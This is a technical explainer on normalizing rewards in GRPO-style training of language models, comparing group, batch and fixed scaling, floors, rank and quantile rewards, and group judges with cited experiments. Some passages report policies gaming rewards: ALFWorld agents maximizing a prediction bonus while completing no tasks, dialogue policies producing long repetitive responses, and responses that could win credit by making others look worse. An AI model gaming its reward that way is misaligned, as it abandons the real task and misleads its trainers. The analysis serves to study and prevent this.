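The best code review's score is four times as far above its group mean as the best summary's. Batch scaling, a fixed factor and no division all preserve that ratio in the advantages. Group scaling gives the summary the larger advantage. With the floor, the code review's advantage is larger again, but only 1.4 times the summary's.

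*Batch scaling* has two versions that are easy to confuse. *Magistral* (2025), a report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, subtracts the group mean and then takes the standard deviation of the results across a minibatch, the set of responses used for one optimization step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, a comparison of training techniques subtitled *Tricks or Traps?*, define batch normalization using the standard deviation of the raw rewards. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who proposed Dr. GRPO.)

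The raw standard deviation includes the differences between prompts, so the judge's leniency affects it. In the running example it is 2.90 points, compared with 1.24 for the centered version. If the judge became as generous with proofs as with emails, the raw figure would fall to 2.06 and every advantage in the batch would grow by 41 percent, even though the score gaps between responses to the same prompt had not changed. The centered standard deviation would stay the same.

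Both versions depend on what else is in the batch. Without the code reviews, the centered standard deviation would be 0.63, and the best email's advantage would rise from 0.80 to 1.59. This effect is smaller in batches with hundreds of prompts. Batch scaling also doesn't help when the scores within every group are close together. If all the groups looked like the summaries, σ_batch would be 0.43 and the best summary would get 1.73 again.

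A *fixed factor* avoids this dependence. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the group mean from rewards between 0 and 1 and multiplies the result by 6. For scores out of 10, this is the same as the factor of 0.6 in the table, and it treats every group as if its standard deviation were 1.67 points. The code reviews have a wider spread than this, so they get larger advantages than under group scaling, and the other three prompts get smaller ones. The developer has to choose the factor, and a value that suits the start of training may be too small once the policy's responses become more alike.

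The *floor* is a larger version of the tiny constant that many programs add to avoid dividing by zero. It has little effect on groups whose spread is well above it but stops very small gaps from producing large advantages. If averaged judge scores are 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the top response gets an advantage of 1.73 under group scaling and 0.14 with a floor of 0.5. Dividing by the larger of σ_group and 0.5 is a weaker alternative that would give the best summary 1.50 instead of 0.80.

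The judge's noise is a sensible starting value for the floor, because score gaps smaller than the noise carry little information. In the earlier example with business plans and thank-you notes, the noise was 0.5 points. Adding a floor of 0.5 gives the thank-you notes, whose scores are unreliable, 30 percent of the update, compared with 7 percent without division and 50 percent with division but no floor.

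### Scaling and the learning rate

Batch scaling, a fixed factor and no division all give the prompts in a batch the same relative weights, so within one batch these options differ only in the overall size of the update. In plain gradient descent, changing this size is the same as changing the learning rate. If the scores in the running example ranged from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square advantage would be 0.12 without division and 1 with group or batch scaling, so switching off the division would also make the steps about eight times smaller.

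The effect is weaker with Adam, the optimizer that Weng and colleagues used. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size, so multiplying every advantage by 6 leaves the steps almost unchanged. The multiplication still weakens any KL penalty relative to the reward, so Weng and colleagues' penalty coefficient of 0.001 acts like one of about 0.00017 on the original rewards. Larger advantages also more often trigger gradient clipping, a common cap on the size of each gradient.

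Any comparison of denominators can therefore confuse a change in which prompts matter most with a change in how strongly the reward drives the policy overall. Ideally, an experiment would hold the average size of the advantages constant. Weng and colleagues chose their factor to keep advantages about as large as in ordinary group scaling.

### Experiments with a reward model

Li and colleagues ran the clearest test with graded scores. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. At each step, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored eight responses to each of 32 prompts.

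They compared training with and without group scaling for three rewards. The first was the reward model's score alone. The other two multiplied that score by a measure of how much a response differed from the rest of its group, one comparing four-word sequences and the other comparing meaning. The table shows the result with group scaling, then without it.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Creative Arena-Hard win rate (%) | Distinct answers |
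|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × new word sequences | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a judge, here GPT-4o, to compare the trained model's responses with another model's. The last column shows how many answers with different meanings the trained model gives when it responds to the same prompt repeatedly. Dropping the division improved eight of the nine results, and the one decline was small.

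The Arena-Hard differences are somewhat uncertain. For the quality reward, the uncertainty interval is 57.6 to 65.6 with division and 64.6 to 70.8 without it, so the two overlap slightly. Li and colleagues trained one model per method, so these intervals don't include variation between training runs. The comparison also has no run with batch scaling, which would have helped separate the effect of prompt weighting from that of advantage size.

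Li and colleagues report that the improvement didn't carry over to mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1, where division had little effect. They attribute the difference to noise, since a checker that marks answers right or wrong makes few random errors.

### Experiments with a judge

Weng and colleagues' reward comes mostly from a judge. A language model writes a rubric for each prompt in advance, and the judge marks every criterion as met, partly met or not met. The judge also rates the whole response from 0 to 10. Short programs check requirements such as word limits exactly. The reward is a weighted average of these parts, and the weight of the overall rating falls steadily to zero over 800 training steps.

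One experiment compared group scaling with the fixed factor of 6 by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B once with each, using Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. The two runs looked similar at first. Later, the fixed-factor run improved faster and reached a higher peak on both the training reward and IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check.

Weng and colleagues call this a diagnostic experiment and show its results only as smoothed curves. It used a different judge from their main training runs. The IFEval result is still useful because IFEval scores responses without the judge.

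They attribute this to group scaling enlarging small gaps. Group scaling turns both rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The fixed factor turns the first set into −3, 0 and 3, and the second into −0.3, 0 and 0.3.

They also measured how much the noise in their reward could matter by taking 16 responses to each of 100 prompts and scoring every response ten times. With the judge's scores alone, 18.6 percent of advantages changed sign between scoring runs. Adding the exact checks reduced this to 11.8 percent. They chose prompts on which some responses met more of the checkable requirements than others, so these rates may differ on ordinary prompts.

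The main training runs all used the fixed factor. Four policies gained an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points across five instruction-following and writing benchmarks. This shows that training on judge scores can work well without group scaling, but there were no matching runs with group scaling for comparison.

In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of centering judge scores. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, worked on mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 64 attempts. A copy of the same model judged each attempt against a reference solution that the policy couldn't see. The judge rated progress from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled these ratings to between 0 and 1.

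In one version of the method, the judge scored a solution repeatedly as it grew longer, so each part of the solution got its own advantage. The researchers compared three baselines for these scores:

- the final score of the same solution
- the score just before the new part
- the average over all parts of all solutions in the group

Suppose the judge scores a solution at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 as it grows. Comparing each score with the previous one gives the second and third parts 0.25 each. Comparing with a group average of 0.5 gives them 0 and 0.25. (The first two baselines need a special rule for one part of the solution, the last or the first.)

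All three baselines gave a similar chance that at least one of k attempts at a held-out problem is correct. None of the three divides by a standard deviation, so the experiment doesn't test the choice of denominator. In another version, the judge scored only complete solutions, and the researchers kept GRPO-style normalization. On three sets of competition problems, both versions did better than training on right-or-wrong rewards, so normalizing judge scores in the GRPO style doesn't always spoil training.

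### Experiments with right-or-wrong rewards

*Magistral* compared group scaling, minibatch scaling and no scaling, and found no significant difference in benchmark performance or in how quickly responses grew longer. Mistral then used minibatch scaling for all its experiments.

Programs checked the answers, so the reward was nearly binary. A response earned 0.1 for following the required format and another 0.9 for a correct answer, with small adjustments for length and language. Mistral had also removed problems that its models never solved or nearly always solved. This left fewer groups in which almost all responses were right or almost all were wrong, which is where group scaling and batch scaling differ most.

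Liu, Liu and colleagues found that the result depends on the difficulty of the problems. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on mathematics, with 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem. The easy and hard sets each contained 5,000 problems. The easy problems were school-level, and the hard ones came mostly from the difficult end of a larger collection.

In one experiment, removing the division from batch normalization made training more stable and more accurate on easy problems. The policy soon answered almost all of these problems correctly, so the standard deviation of the rewards became very small and dividing by it produced very large updates. On hard problems, the standard deviation stayed high and removing the division made little difference.

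If half the answers in a batch are correct, subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation gives a wrong answer an advantage of −1. If 95 percent are correct, the standard deviation is 0.22 and a wrong answer gets −4.4. Without the division, a wrong answer gets −0.5 in the first case and −0.95 in the second.

In another experiment, they subtracted the group mean and divided by either the group or the batch standard deviation. Batch scaling gave higher accuracy at both model sizes. They suggest that the batch standard deviation shrinks the gradients and so prevents excessive updates. If so, a lower learning rate with group scaling might have closed some of the gap. They report the results as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

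### When group scaling helped

The recommendation study *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* provides the best evidence for group scaling. Its policies write ranked lists of films, books or music in response to Reddit requests. The standard method scores each title without a judge, giving it 1 if a particular person who answered the request also suggested it and 0 otherwise.

The study compared group and batch scaling in ten combinations of model and dataset. Each result is the percentage of the people's suggestions that appeared in the model's top 20.

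| Dataset | Model | Group scaling | Batch scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Qwen3.5-2B | 20.97 | 20.43 |
| Films | Qwen3.5-4B | 23.56 | 23.16 |
| Films | Qwen3.5-9B | 24.05 | 23.95 |
| Films | Qwen3.5-27B | 25.17 | 23.96 |
| Films | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.74 | 24.58 |
| Films | Llama-3.2-3B | 21.93 | 22.28 |
| Films | Llama-3.1-8B | 24.22 | 23.89 |
| Books | Qwen3.5-2B | 29.34 | 29.35 |
| Books | Qwen3.5-4B | 30.40 | 30.51 |
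| Music | Qwen3.5-2B | 13.40 | 13.71 |

Group scaling scored higher in six cases and batch scaling in four. On average, group scaling led by 0.2 points, and more than half of that came from the 27-billion-parameter model. Each result comes from a single random seed, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

Group scaling with the graded reward described earlier, the fraction of people who had suggested each title, was unstable on Llama-3.2-3B but succeeded on Qwen3.5-2B. In the Llama run, the KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The Qwen run also used extra rewards and a cap to control the length of the lists. Its final result was within 0.1 points of the result with a reward of 1 for any title that anyone had suggested, and group scaling helped with both rewards.

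The two runs differ in both the model and the length control, so it's unclear which one prevented the failure. They still show that group scaling can help even when rewards are graded.

### A small bonus that took over

Group scaling can cause much more damage when a reward combines a large component with a small one. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language models to act as agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Completing a task earned 10 points and failing earned none. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and a fixed rule scored the prediction. The agent received 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step, with a decline counting as a loss. These rewards could total at most 0.1 points over a task.

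Eleven runs that combined this bonus with group scaling collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly while completing almost no tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought them back to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

The explanation takes one line of algebra. When every attempt in a group fails, only the bonuses differ. If attempt i has bonus λ × s_i, with average λ × s̄ and standard deviation λ × σ_s, group scaling gives

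(λ × s_i − λ × s̄) / (λ × σ_s) = (s_i − s̄) / σ_s

The coefficient λ disappears, so lowering it doesn't weaken the bonus in these groups. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in every case, and the final success rate was 0 or 1 percent.

Group scaling could easily magnify small differences in a judge's scores. Suppose a checker gives 10 points for a correct answer and a judge adds up to 0.1 for style. Under group scaling, four wrong answers with style bonuses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 get the same advantages as the code reviews in the running example, up to 1.34. On problems that the policy can't yet solve, it would learn only about style, and from full-sized advantages. Without division, the largest advantage would be 0.03. With batch scaling, it would be about 0.01 if the batch contained one other group with two correct and two wrong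 answers.

Wang's setting was unusually vulnerable. The software treated every step of every attempt as a separate member of the group, so a group could have up to 200 members instead of four. When the standard deviation uses n − 1 in its denominator, the largest possible advantage in a group of n is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four members and about 14 for 200. The agents could also easily exploit the bonus by seeking out predictable situations. *Magistral*'s small rewards for format, length and language didn't cause a similar collapse, perhaps because Mistral removed problems its models never solved.

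With or without the division, no version of the prediction reward measurably outperformed training without the reward in ALFWorld or in WebShop, a simulated online store.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from how widely the group standard deviations vary. With right-or-wrong rewards and eight responses per group, they differ by a factor of at most 1.5 between groups that contain both right and wrong responses, which fits the small differences in *Magistral*, in Li and colleagues' mathematics test and in most of the recommendation results. The choice of denominator can matter much more with graded scores, because their standard deviations can vary more widely. In the running example, they range from 0.43 to 2.24, a factor of 5.2.

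The reason a group's standard deviation is small also matters. When a checker marks one answer in eight as correct, the spread is small because success is rare, and giving that group extra weight may help the policy learn a difficult problem. When a judge gives nearly equal scores, most of the spread may be noise, as it was for the thank-you notes. This would explain why dropping group scaling helped with Li and colleagues' reward model but not with their mathematics problems. It doesn't explain why group scaling helped with the graded recommendation reward, so reward noise can't be the only factor.

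The harm from group scaling can also emerge later in training, so a short test at the start could miss it. Weng and colleagues' two runs were similar at first and separated later. They observe that responses to the same prompt become closer in quality as training continues. As these true differences shrink, the judge's noise stays about the same.

Some of the differences may also come from the size of the updates. Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of batch scaling to smaller gradients, and in Li and colleagues' comparison, the size of the advantages changed along with the prompt weights. None of these studies compared group, batch and floored scaling on the same judge scores while holding the average size of the advantages constant.

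None of these experiments measured the judge's spread factor either. A developer with strong evidence that this factor varies between prompts might reasonably keep group scaling despite Li and colleagues' results. A minimum denominator set at the level of the judge's noise would then limit the damage from nearly equal scores.

Before comparing denominators, a developer can check whether the choice is likely to matter by measuring the group standard deviations in a few training batches. If they vary by a factor of 1.5 or less, the choice will probably make little difference. If they vary by a factor of five and the smallest are close to the judge's noise, group scaling will give a lot of weight to noise.

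### Settings in training software

In late 2025 versions of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, the `scale_rewards` setting accepts `group`, `batch` or `none`, with `group` as the default. The `batch` option uses the standard deviation of the raw rewards, so differences in leniency between prompts affect the size of the update. In verl, another open-source library, `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` turned group scaling on by default in the same period, and setting it to false left only the subtraction of the mean. Defaults can change between versions, so it is safer to set these options explicitly and record them with the results.

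Both of these settings add only a small floor to the standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, which used TRL, added 0.0001, and Wang's software added 0.000001 by default. A larger floor should match the scale of the scores, since 0.5 for scores out of 10 corresponds to 0.05 for scores between 0 and 1.

Weng and colleagues used verl and a second library, slime, with group scaling switched off. Developers who do the same with scores between 0 and 1 should consider adding a fixed factor, especially if training includes a KL penalty. For agents that take many steps, they may also want to check whether the software calculates the standard deviation over complete attempts or individual steps, because pooling the steps allowed the very large advantages in Wang's experiments.

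## Replacing scores by ranks within each prompt

A rank transform replaces each score with its rank among the responses to the same prompt. The best of four responses then gets the same reward whether it won by 0.1 points or by 5. This removes the judge's scale more completely than subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation, but it also discards how much better one response is than another.

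In the two main experiments so far, training on ranks mostly did better than standard GRPO. Both experiments used reward models instead of a prompted judge. They also changed the size of the advantages as well as their shape, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from ranking.

### What ranks keep and what they lose

Applying a strictly increasing function to all the scores on a prompt leaves their ranks unchanged, even if the judge's scale is shifted, stretched or bent differently on each prompt. Subtracting the mean removes only the shift, and also dividing by the standard deviation removes the stretch but not the bend.

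Suppose the judge compresses the top of its scale, so that the code reviews in the running example score 2, 5, 7 and 7.5 instead of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Group scaling now gives them advantages of −1.56, −0.17, 0.75 and 0.98 instead of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, but their ranks stay the same. Ranks can't correct noise that puts two responses in the wrong order, or separate responses that the judge has rounded to the same number.

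Ranks distort the differences between scores when the gaps are uneven. Suppose four summaries score 1, 7, 7.5 and 8, because the first one describes the wrong article. Group scaling gives −1.72, 0.40, 0.57 and 0.75, so the policy learns mainly to avoid the failure. Evenly spaced ranks from −2 to 2 give −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2. The policy then becomes less likely to write the summary that scored 7, even though it is nearly as good as the best one, because it is below the group's median.

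Ranks also share the main weakness of group scaling, which is that gaps produced by noise lead to full-sized advantages. Ranks can make this problem worse. With averaged scores of 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.10, group scaling gives the third response −0.32, while ranks give it 0.67.

Finally, ranks can favor risky behavior. Suppose a policy can answer medical questions in a cautious style that always scores 6, or in a bold style that scores 7 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the rest. The bold style averages 4.2, but it beats the cautious style 60 percent of the time. If the policy can't tell in advance which bold answers will fail, ranking favors the bold style, whereas subtracting the mean would favor the cautious one.

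### GOPO

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace GRPO's advantage with evenly spaced ranks. Their method is short for "group ordinal policy optimization", and its formula is

advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4 / (G − 1)

The best response has rank 1 and the worst has rank G, so the advantages run from 2 down to −2. The table applies the formula to the running example, where tied responses each get the average of their ranks.

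| Prompt | Scores | GOPO advantages | Share of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Emails | 8, 9, 9, 10 | −2, 0, 0, 2 | 26% |
| B: Proofs | 1, 2, 2, 3 | −2, 0, 0, 2 | 26% |
| C: Code reviews | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 | 29% |
| D: Summaries | 7, 7, 7, 8 | −0.67, −0.67, −0.67, 2 | 18% |

Without ties, every prompt would have an equal share, as under group scaling. Averaging tied ranks lowers the share of groups with many ties, so the summaries now count for less than the code reviews. When a group contains only two different scores, using averaged ranks is the same as subtracting the mean score and multiplying by a constant. For right-or-wrong rewards, the constant is 2G/(G − 1), so ranking differs from Dr. GRPO only in the size of the update.

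Choi and colleagues give no rule for ties, so the outcome depends on how the code sorts equal scores. This hardly matters for their reward models, whose scores have many decimal places, but judges often give equal scores. Random tie-breaking would give the three tied summaries 0.67, −0.67 and −2 in an arbitrary order. Their average is still −0.67, so the expected update doesn't change, but individual updates become noisier. The effect is worst in a zero-spread group, where averaged ranks give every response an advantage of zero, while random tie-breaking assigns advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2 at random to four equally scored responses.

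The argument for GOPO is that reward models learn from comparisons, so their ordering of responses is more reliable than the distances between their scores. This is only partly convincing, because the Bradley–Terry rule gives meaning to the gaps within a prompt. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73 percent chance that people prefer the higher-scored response, and a gap of 0.1 to 52 percent. Ranks treat these gaps alike, so the case for using ranks depends on how inaccurate the gaps are in practice.

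### What the GOPO experiments found

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarizing Reddit posts and on general chat. Each training step used 128 prompts with eight responses each. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored all the responses except the smallest model's chat responses, for which they used a different reward model, QRM.

At regular points in training, GPT-5 compared responses from the GOPO policy with those from a GRPO policy trained for the same number of steps. It chose a winner on each of five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the response that won a majority of the criteria won the comparison. The table shows the percentage of comparisons GOPO won, averaged over all checkpoints. A higher sampling temperature makes the policy's choice of words more random.

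| Policy | Task | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Summaries | 55.2 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| 1.7B | Chat | 51.6 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| 4B | Summaries | 53.7 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| 4B | Chat | 53.7 | 53.2 | 51.7 |
| 8B | Summaries | 58.3 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| 8B | Chat | 54.6 | 52.6 | 52.5 |

GOPO did better on every average, but mostly by a small margin, and win rates at individual checkpoints ranged from 46 to 62 percent. Its advantage was clearest in summarization with the largest policy, while the two methods were almost even in chat with the smallest policy.

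GOPO also learned faster, typically matching GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts in about half as many steps. In summarization, for example, the 8-billion-parameter policy matched it at step 100 of 200. In a separate test on instructions that a program can check, the 1.7-billion-parameter policy reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints with GOPO. That result is useful because it doesn't depend on scores from a language model.

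### Better signal or larger steps

GOPO's advantages are also larger than GRPO's. The variance of the numbers from 1 to G is (G² − 1)/12, and GOPO spaces its advantages 4/(G − 1) apart. Without ties, their mean square is therefore

(G² − 1)/12 × 16/(G − 1)² = 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

For groups of eight this is 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO, so a typical GOPO advantage is 31 percent larger. In groups of four it would be 49 percent larger.

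Choi and colleagues prove that the random part of the gradient grows in the same proportion. They point out that larger gradients make the KL divergence from the starting policy rise faster, and their summarization runs show this. But they compare GOPO and GRPO after equal numbers of steps, and don't report a GRPO run with its advantages enlarged to match or a comparison at equal KL divergence. The experiments therefore can't separate the benefit of ranking from that of moving further at each step.

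The difference could be large enough to matter. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites earlier work in which performance at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, then levels off or falls. If GOPO had 1.71 times GRPO's divergence at some early step, this relationship would predict a gain 1.31 times as large, even if GOPO's signal were no better.

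Another result supports this. When GOPO first matched GRPO's best held-out reward, GPT-5 preferred its responses to those of the final GRPO policy only 50 to 53 percent of the time, so GOPO had reached about the same quality sooner.

However, Adam would cancel most of this increase, so the main remaining effect would be to weaken the KL penalty to about 0.76 times its nominal strength. A developer can easily test this by multiplying GOPO's advantages by 0.76 for groups of eight, which gives them the same mean square as GRPO's.

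In large groups, a single outlier score has less influence under GOPO than under GRPO, and rescaling wouldn't remove this benefit. GOPO's advantages can't exceed 2, while an outlier's advantage under GRPO can reach √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for groups of eight and 7.9 for groups of 64.

### Quantile rewards

A *quantile transform* replaces a score by the fraction of responses that score no higher. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, estimate this fraction from the response group and then subtract the group mean:

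reward = (number of responses in the group with an equal or lower score) / G

The count includes the response itself. The code reviews get rewards of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and advantages of −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. These advantages are GOPO's multiplied by a constant.

The two methods differ when scores tie. The three summaries that scored 7 tie, so each gets 0.75 and the best gets 1. The best summary's advantage is only 0.19. If the scores had been 7, 8, 8 and 8 instead, the worst summary's advantage would be −0.56, and the sum of squared advantages would be nine times as large, although the scores are equally spread out. Under this rule, the policy therefore learns more from a single failure than from a single success. Counting each tie as half a win removes the asymmetry and gives the same result as averaging the tied ranks.

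As the group grows, the reward approaches the response's quantile among responses sampled from the previous policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in this limit and without a KL penalty toward the reference policy, an ideal update produces a policy that beats the previous one at least half the time, according to the reward model.

Even with that guarantee, a policy could keep beating its predecessor without making progress. For example, if three policies produce scores of (2, 4, 9), (1, 6, 8) and (3, 5, 7), with each score equally likely, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times out of nine. Yet all three average 5. Zhu and colleagues also give a weighted version that, in theory, steadily improves the win rate against the reference policy. In their test it performed about the same as the simple version, at 65.4 versus 65.0 percent.

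In their main experiments, they trained Llama3-8B and Pythia-2.8B on summarization and on dialogue. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained policy with the same model before reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the trained policy won.

| Task and policy | GRPO | REINFORCE++ | Quantile reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama3-8B | 52.5% | 51.1% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 57.6% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
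| Dialogue, Llama3-8B | 55.1% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 56.0% | 55.5% | 64.3% |

The quantile reward beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points in all four cases. Its lead over REINFORCE++, which normalizes rewards over the batch, was less than one point in two of them. On mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, the quantile reward averaged 47.4 percent against GRPO's 47.0. Zhu and colleagues also trained with reward models of four sizes, and results varied less across them with the quantile reward than with the other methods.

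In the dialogue runs, GRPO and REINFORCE++ raised the reward model's scores sharply, partly by producing very long and repetitive responses. The quantile reward avoided this. Ranking may have helped, but advantage size is again a possible explanation, here because the advantages are smaller. In groups of eight without ties, the quantile method's advantages have a root mean square of 0.29, compared with 1 for GRPO and 1.31 for GOPO. Smaller advantages make the KL penalty relatively stronger, which limits exploitation of the reward model. GOPO and the quantile method use the same ordering, but GOPO's advantages are 4.6 times as large, which fits the reported benefits of faster learning for GOPO and more restrained learning for the quantile method.

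A developer who wants to emphasize the best and worst responses can replace the ranks with the expected values of sorted draws from a standard normal distribution. For four responses, these values are −1.03, −0.30, 0.30 and 1.03.

### Judges that read the whole group

A developer can have the judge read all the responses together and rank them, instead of ranking scores that the judge gave separately. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this for machine translation in *GRRM*. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who proposed HA-DW.) Their reward model reads a source text with up to four translations, writes a comparison, ranks the translations and gives each a score consistent with the ranking.

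They measured how often different judges ordered a pair of translations correctly. The table averages the results over five human-rated sets and shows a sixth set, of difficult texts, separately. The two trained models started from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Judge | Rated sets, scored separately | Rated sets, read together | Difficult set, scored separately | Difficult set, read together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
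| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 57.2% | 66.4% | 51.3% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% | 64.9% | 47.2% | 81.8% |
| Trained judge | 50.6% | 62.5% | 38.4% | 73.9% |
| Trained Bradley–Terry reward model | 62.8% | n/a | 58.8% | n/a |

Every judge did better when it read the translations together. Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. Separate scoring often gave several translations the top score, and the measure counts a tie as wrong unless the reference ratings are also tied. The Bradley–Terry reward model scores each translation separately but rarely produces ties, and on the five rated sets it was as accurate as the trained judge that reads the translations together.

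The benefit is larger on the difficult set, where the trained group judge clearly beat the reward model. But each pair in this set contains an expert's translation and a machine's, and the test always counts the expert's as better. A judge that sees both may recognize the human style without understanding the idiom that makes the text difficult. Landesberg's tests of direct comparisons also gave mixed results, so joint reading is worth testing on a developer's own tasks before training.

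Yang and colleagues then used the group judge's scores as rewards in GRPO. Compared with the policy before reinforcement learning, translation from English into seven languages improved by an average of 7.5 points on BLEURT, an automatic quality measure, and by 16 points according to a language-model judge.

Scores from such a judge can be compared only within a group. A response scored 8 in one group may be worse than a response scored 6 in another, so the scores can't be used to measure progress or compute a batch-mean baseline.

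### Win rates within the group

The judge can also compare the responses two at a time. Each response's reward is then its *win rate*, the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. If the judge's choices follow a consistent order,

GOPO advantage = 4 × win rate − 2

so win rates carry the same information as ranks. They cost more, since comparing every pair takes 28 judge calls for eight responses, and 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. Scoring the responses separately takes eight.

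Win rates can reveal inconsistency in the judge's preferences. If the judge prefers the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, all three get the same win rate from those comparisons, whereas a forced ranking would put them in an order the comparisons don't support.

### How group-dependent rewards change the objective

When rewards come from ranks, win rates or group judges, a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, so subtracting the group mean can change the direction of the expected update.

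*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* works out the consequence for GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Let own(y) be the expected reward of response y, and let others(y) be the expected total reward of the other G − 1 responses when y is in the group. To raise the group's average reward, the update should follow

average of (own(y) + others(y)) × ∇log π(y)

GRPO instead follows, apart from a constant factor,

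average of (own(y) − others(y) / (G − 1)) × ∇log π(y)

The minus sign comes from the baseline, the group mean that GRPO subtracts from each reward. When a response raises the rewards of the others, it raises this mean and lowers its own advantage. GRPO thus trains the model to produce responses that score higher than the rest of their group.

For win rates, this is mostly what a developer wants. The win rates in a group of G responses always add up to G/2, because each comparison produces one win in total, so the average reward stays at 0.5 throughout training. The policy still improves, because each update favors responses that would beat a typical response from the current policy. But developers have to measure that progress another way, such as by comparing the policy with a fixed older version.

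The group size G matters when the reward combines a win rate with an ordinary score, such as 1 for a correct answer. Subtracting the group mean shrinks the ordinary score's contribution to the expected update by a factor of (G − 1)/G, but not the win rate's, because the mean win rate is constant. The win rate therefore counts G/(G − 1) times as much as intended, which is 1.14 times for groups of eight and twice for pairs. Multiplying the win rate's weight by (G − 1)/G corrects this.

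Win rates can cause a further problem if the judge's preferences form a cycle, for example if it prefers formal answers to chatty ones, chatty to brief, and brief to formal. The update then isn't the gradient of any objective, and the policy may drift from one style to the next instead of settling on one.

The tournament weakens diversity rewards much more, because with these rewards responses are supposed to raise one another's scores. If a response earns a bonus for differing from the rest of its group, its difference also raises the others' bonuses. GRPO counts that shared benefit against the response, which leaves the bonus with no weight in pairs, one third of its proper weight in groups of four, and three sevenths in groups of eight.

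One experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions with the same variety as people in a given country. With two responses per question, GRPO settled on the most common answer, and the squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49. With eight responses it ended at 0.18. A corrected method, Team-GRPO, reached 0.08 in both cases. It gives each response the following advantage:

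total reward of the group − G/(G − 1) × total reward of the group without that response

Computing the second total needs no new model calls if the diversity bonus is based on pairwise distances. A judge that scores the whole group would have to rescore it with each response removed in turn, which adds G calls per group.

Team-GRPO is the wrong choice for win rates because it makes every advantage zero, so the policy learns nothing. The win rates of all eight responses add up to 4. If any one response is removed, the win rates of the other seven add up to 3.5, which scales to 4 when multiplied by 8/7.

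Group judges fall between these cases, because their scores don't have to add up to a constant. If one excellent translation makes the judge score the other seven more harshly, GRPO gives it credit for their lower scores as well as for its own high one. The extra credit is only one seventh of the points they lose. But a response would also get it by making the others look worse without being better itself, for example by claiming that a different wording would be a mistake.

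## Handling ties and scores at the top of the scale

If a generous judge gives the same top score to responses of different quality, no later normalization can recover the differences between them. Subtracting the mean, dividing by a standard deviation and converting to ranks all give equal scores equal advantages.

Suppose four responses deserve 9, 10, 11 and 12, but the judge's scale ends at 10. The table shows their advantages under group scaling.

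| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Judge's score | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Advantage from deserved scores | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Advantage from judge's scores | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The scores no longer rank the best three responses. The second response also gets a positive advantage when it should get a negative one, because the score it deserves is below the group's average of 10.5. The policy learns to avoid the worst response but not to prefer the best one over the other two.

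Subtracting the group mean normally cancels a leniency offset, but not once scores reach the top of the scale. If the judge in the running example became one point more lenient on emails, their scores would go from 8, 9, 9 and 10 to 9, 10, 10 and 10. With another point, all four would score 10 and the group would provide no training signal. The proof scores could rise by the same two points without losing any information. The problem can grow as training improves the emails, because more of them would reach the limit. A strict judge causes a similar problem at the bottom of the scale, where several weak responses may all get zero.

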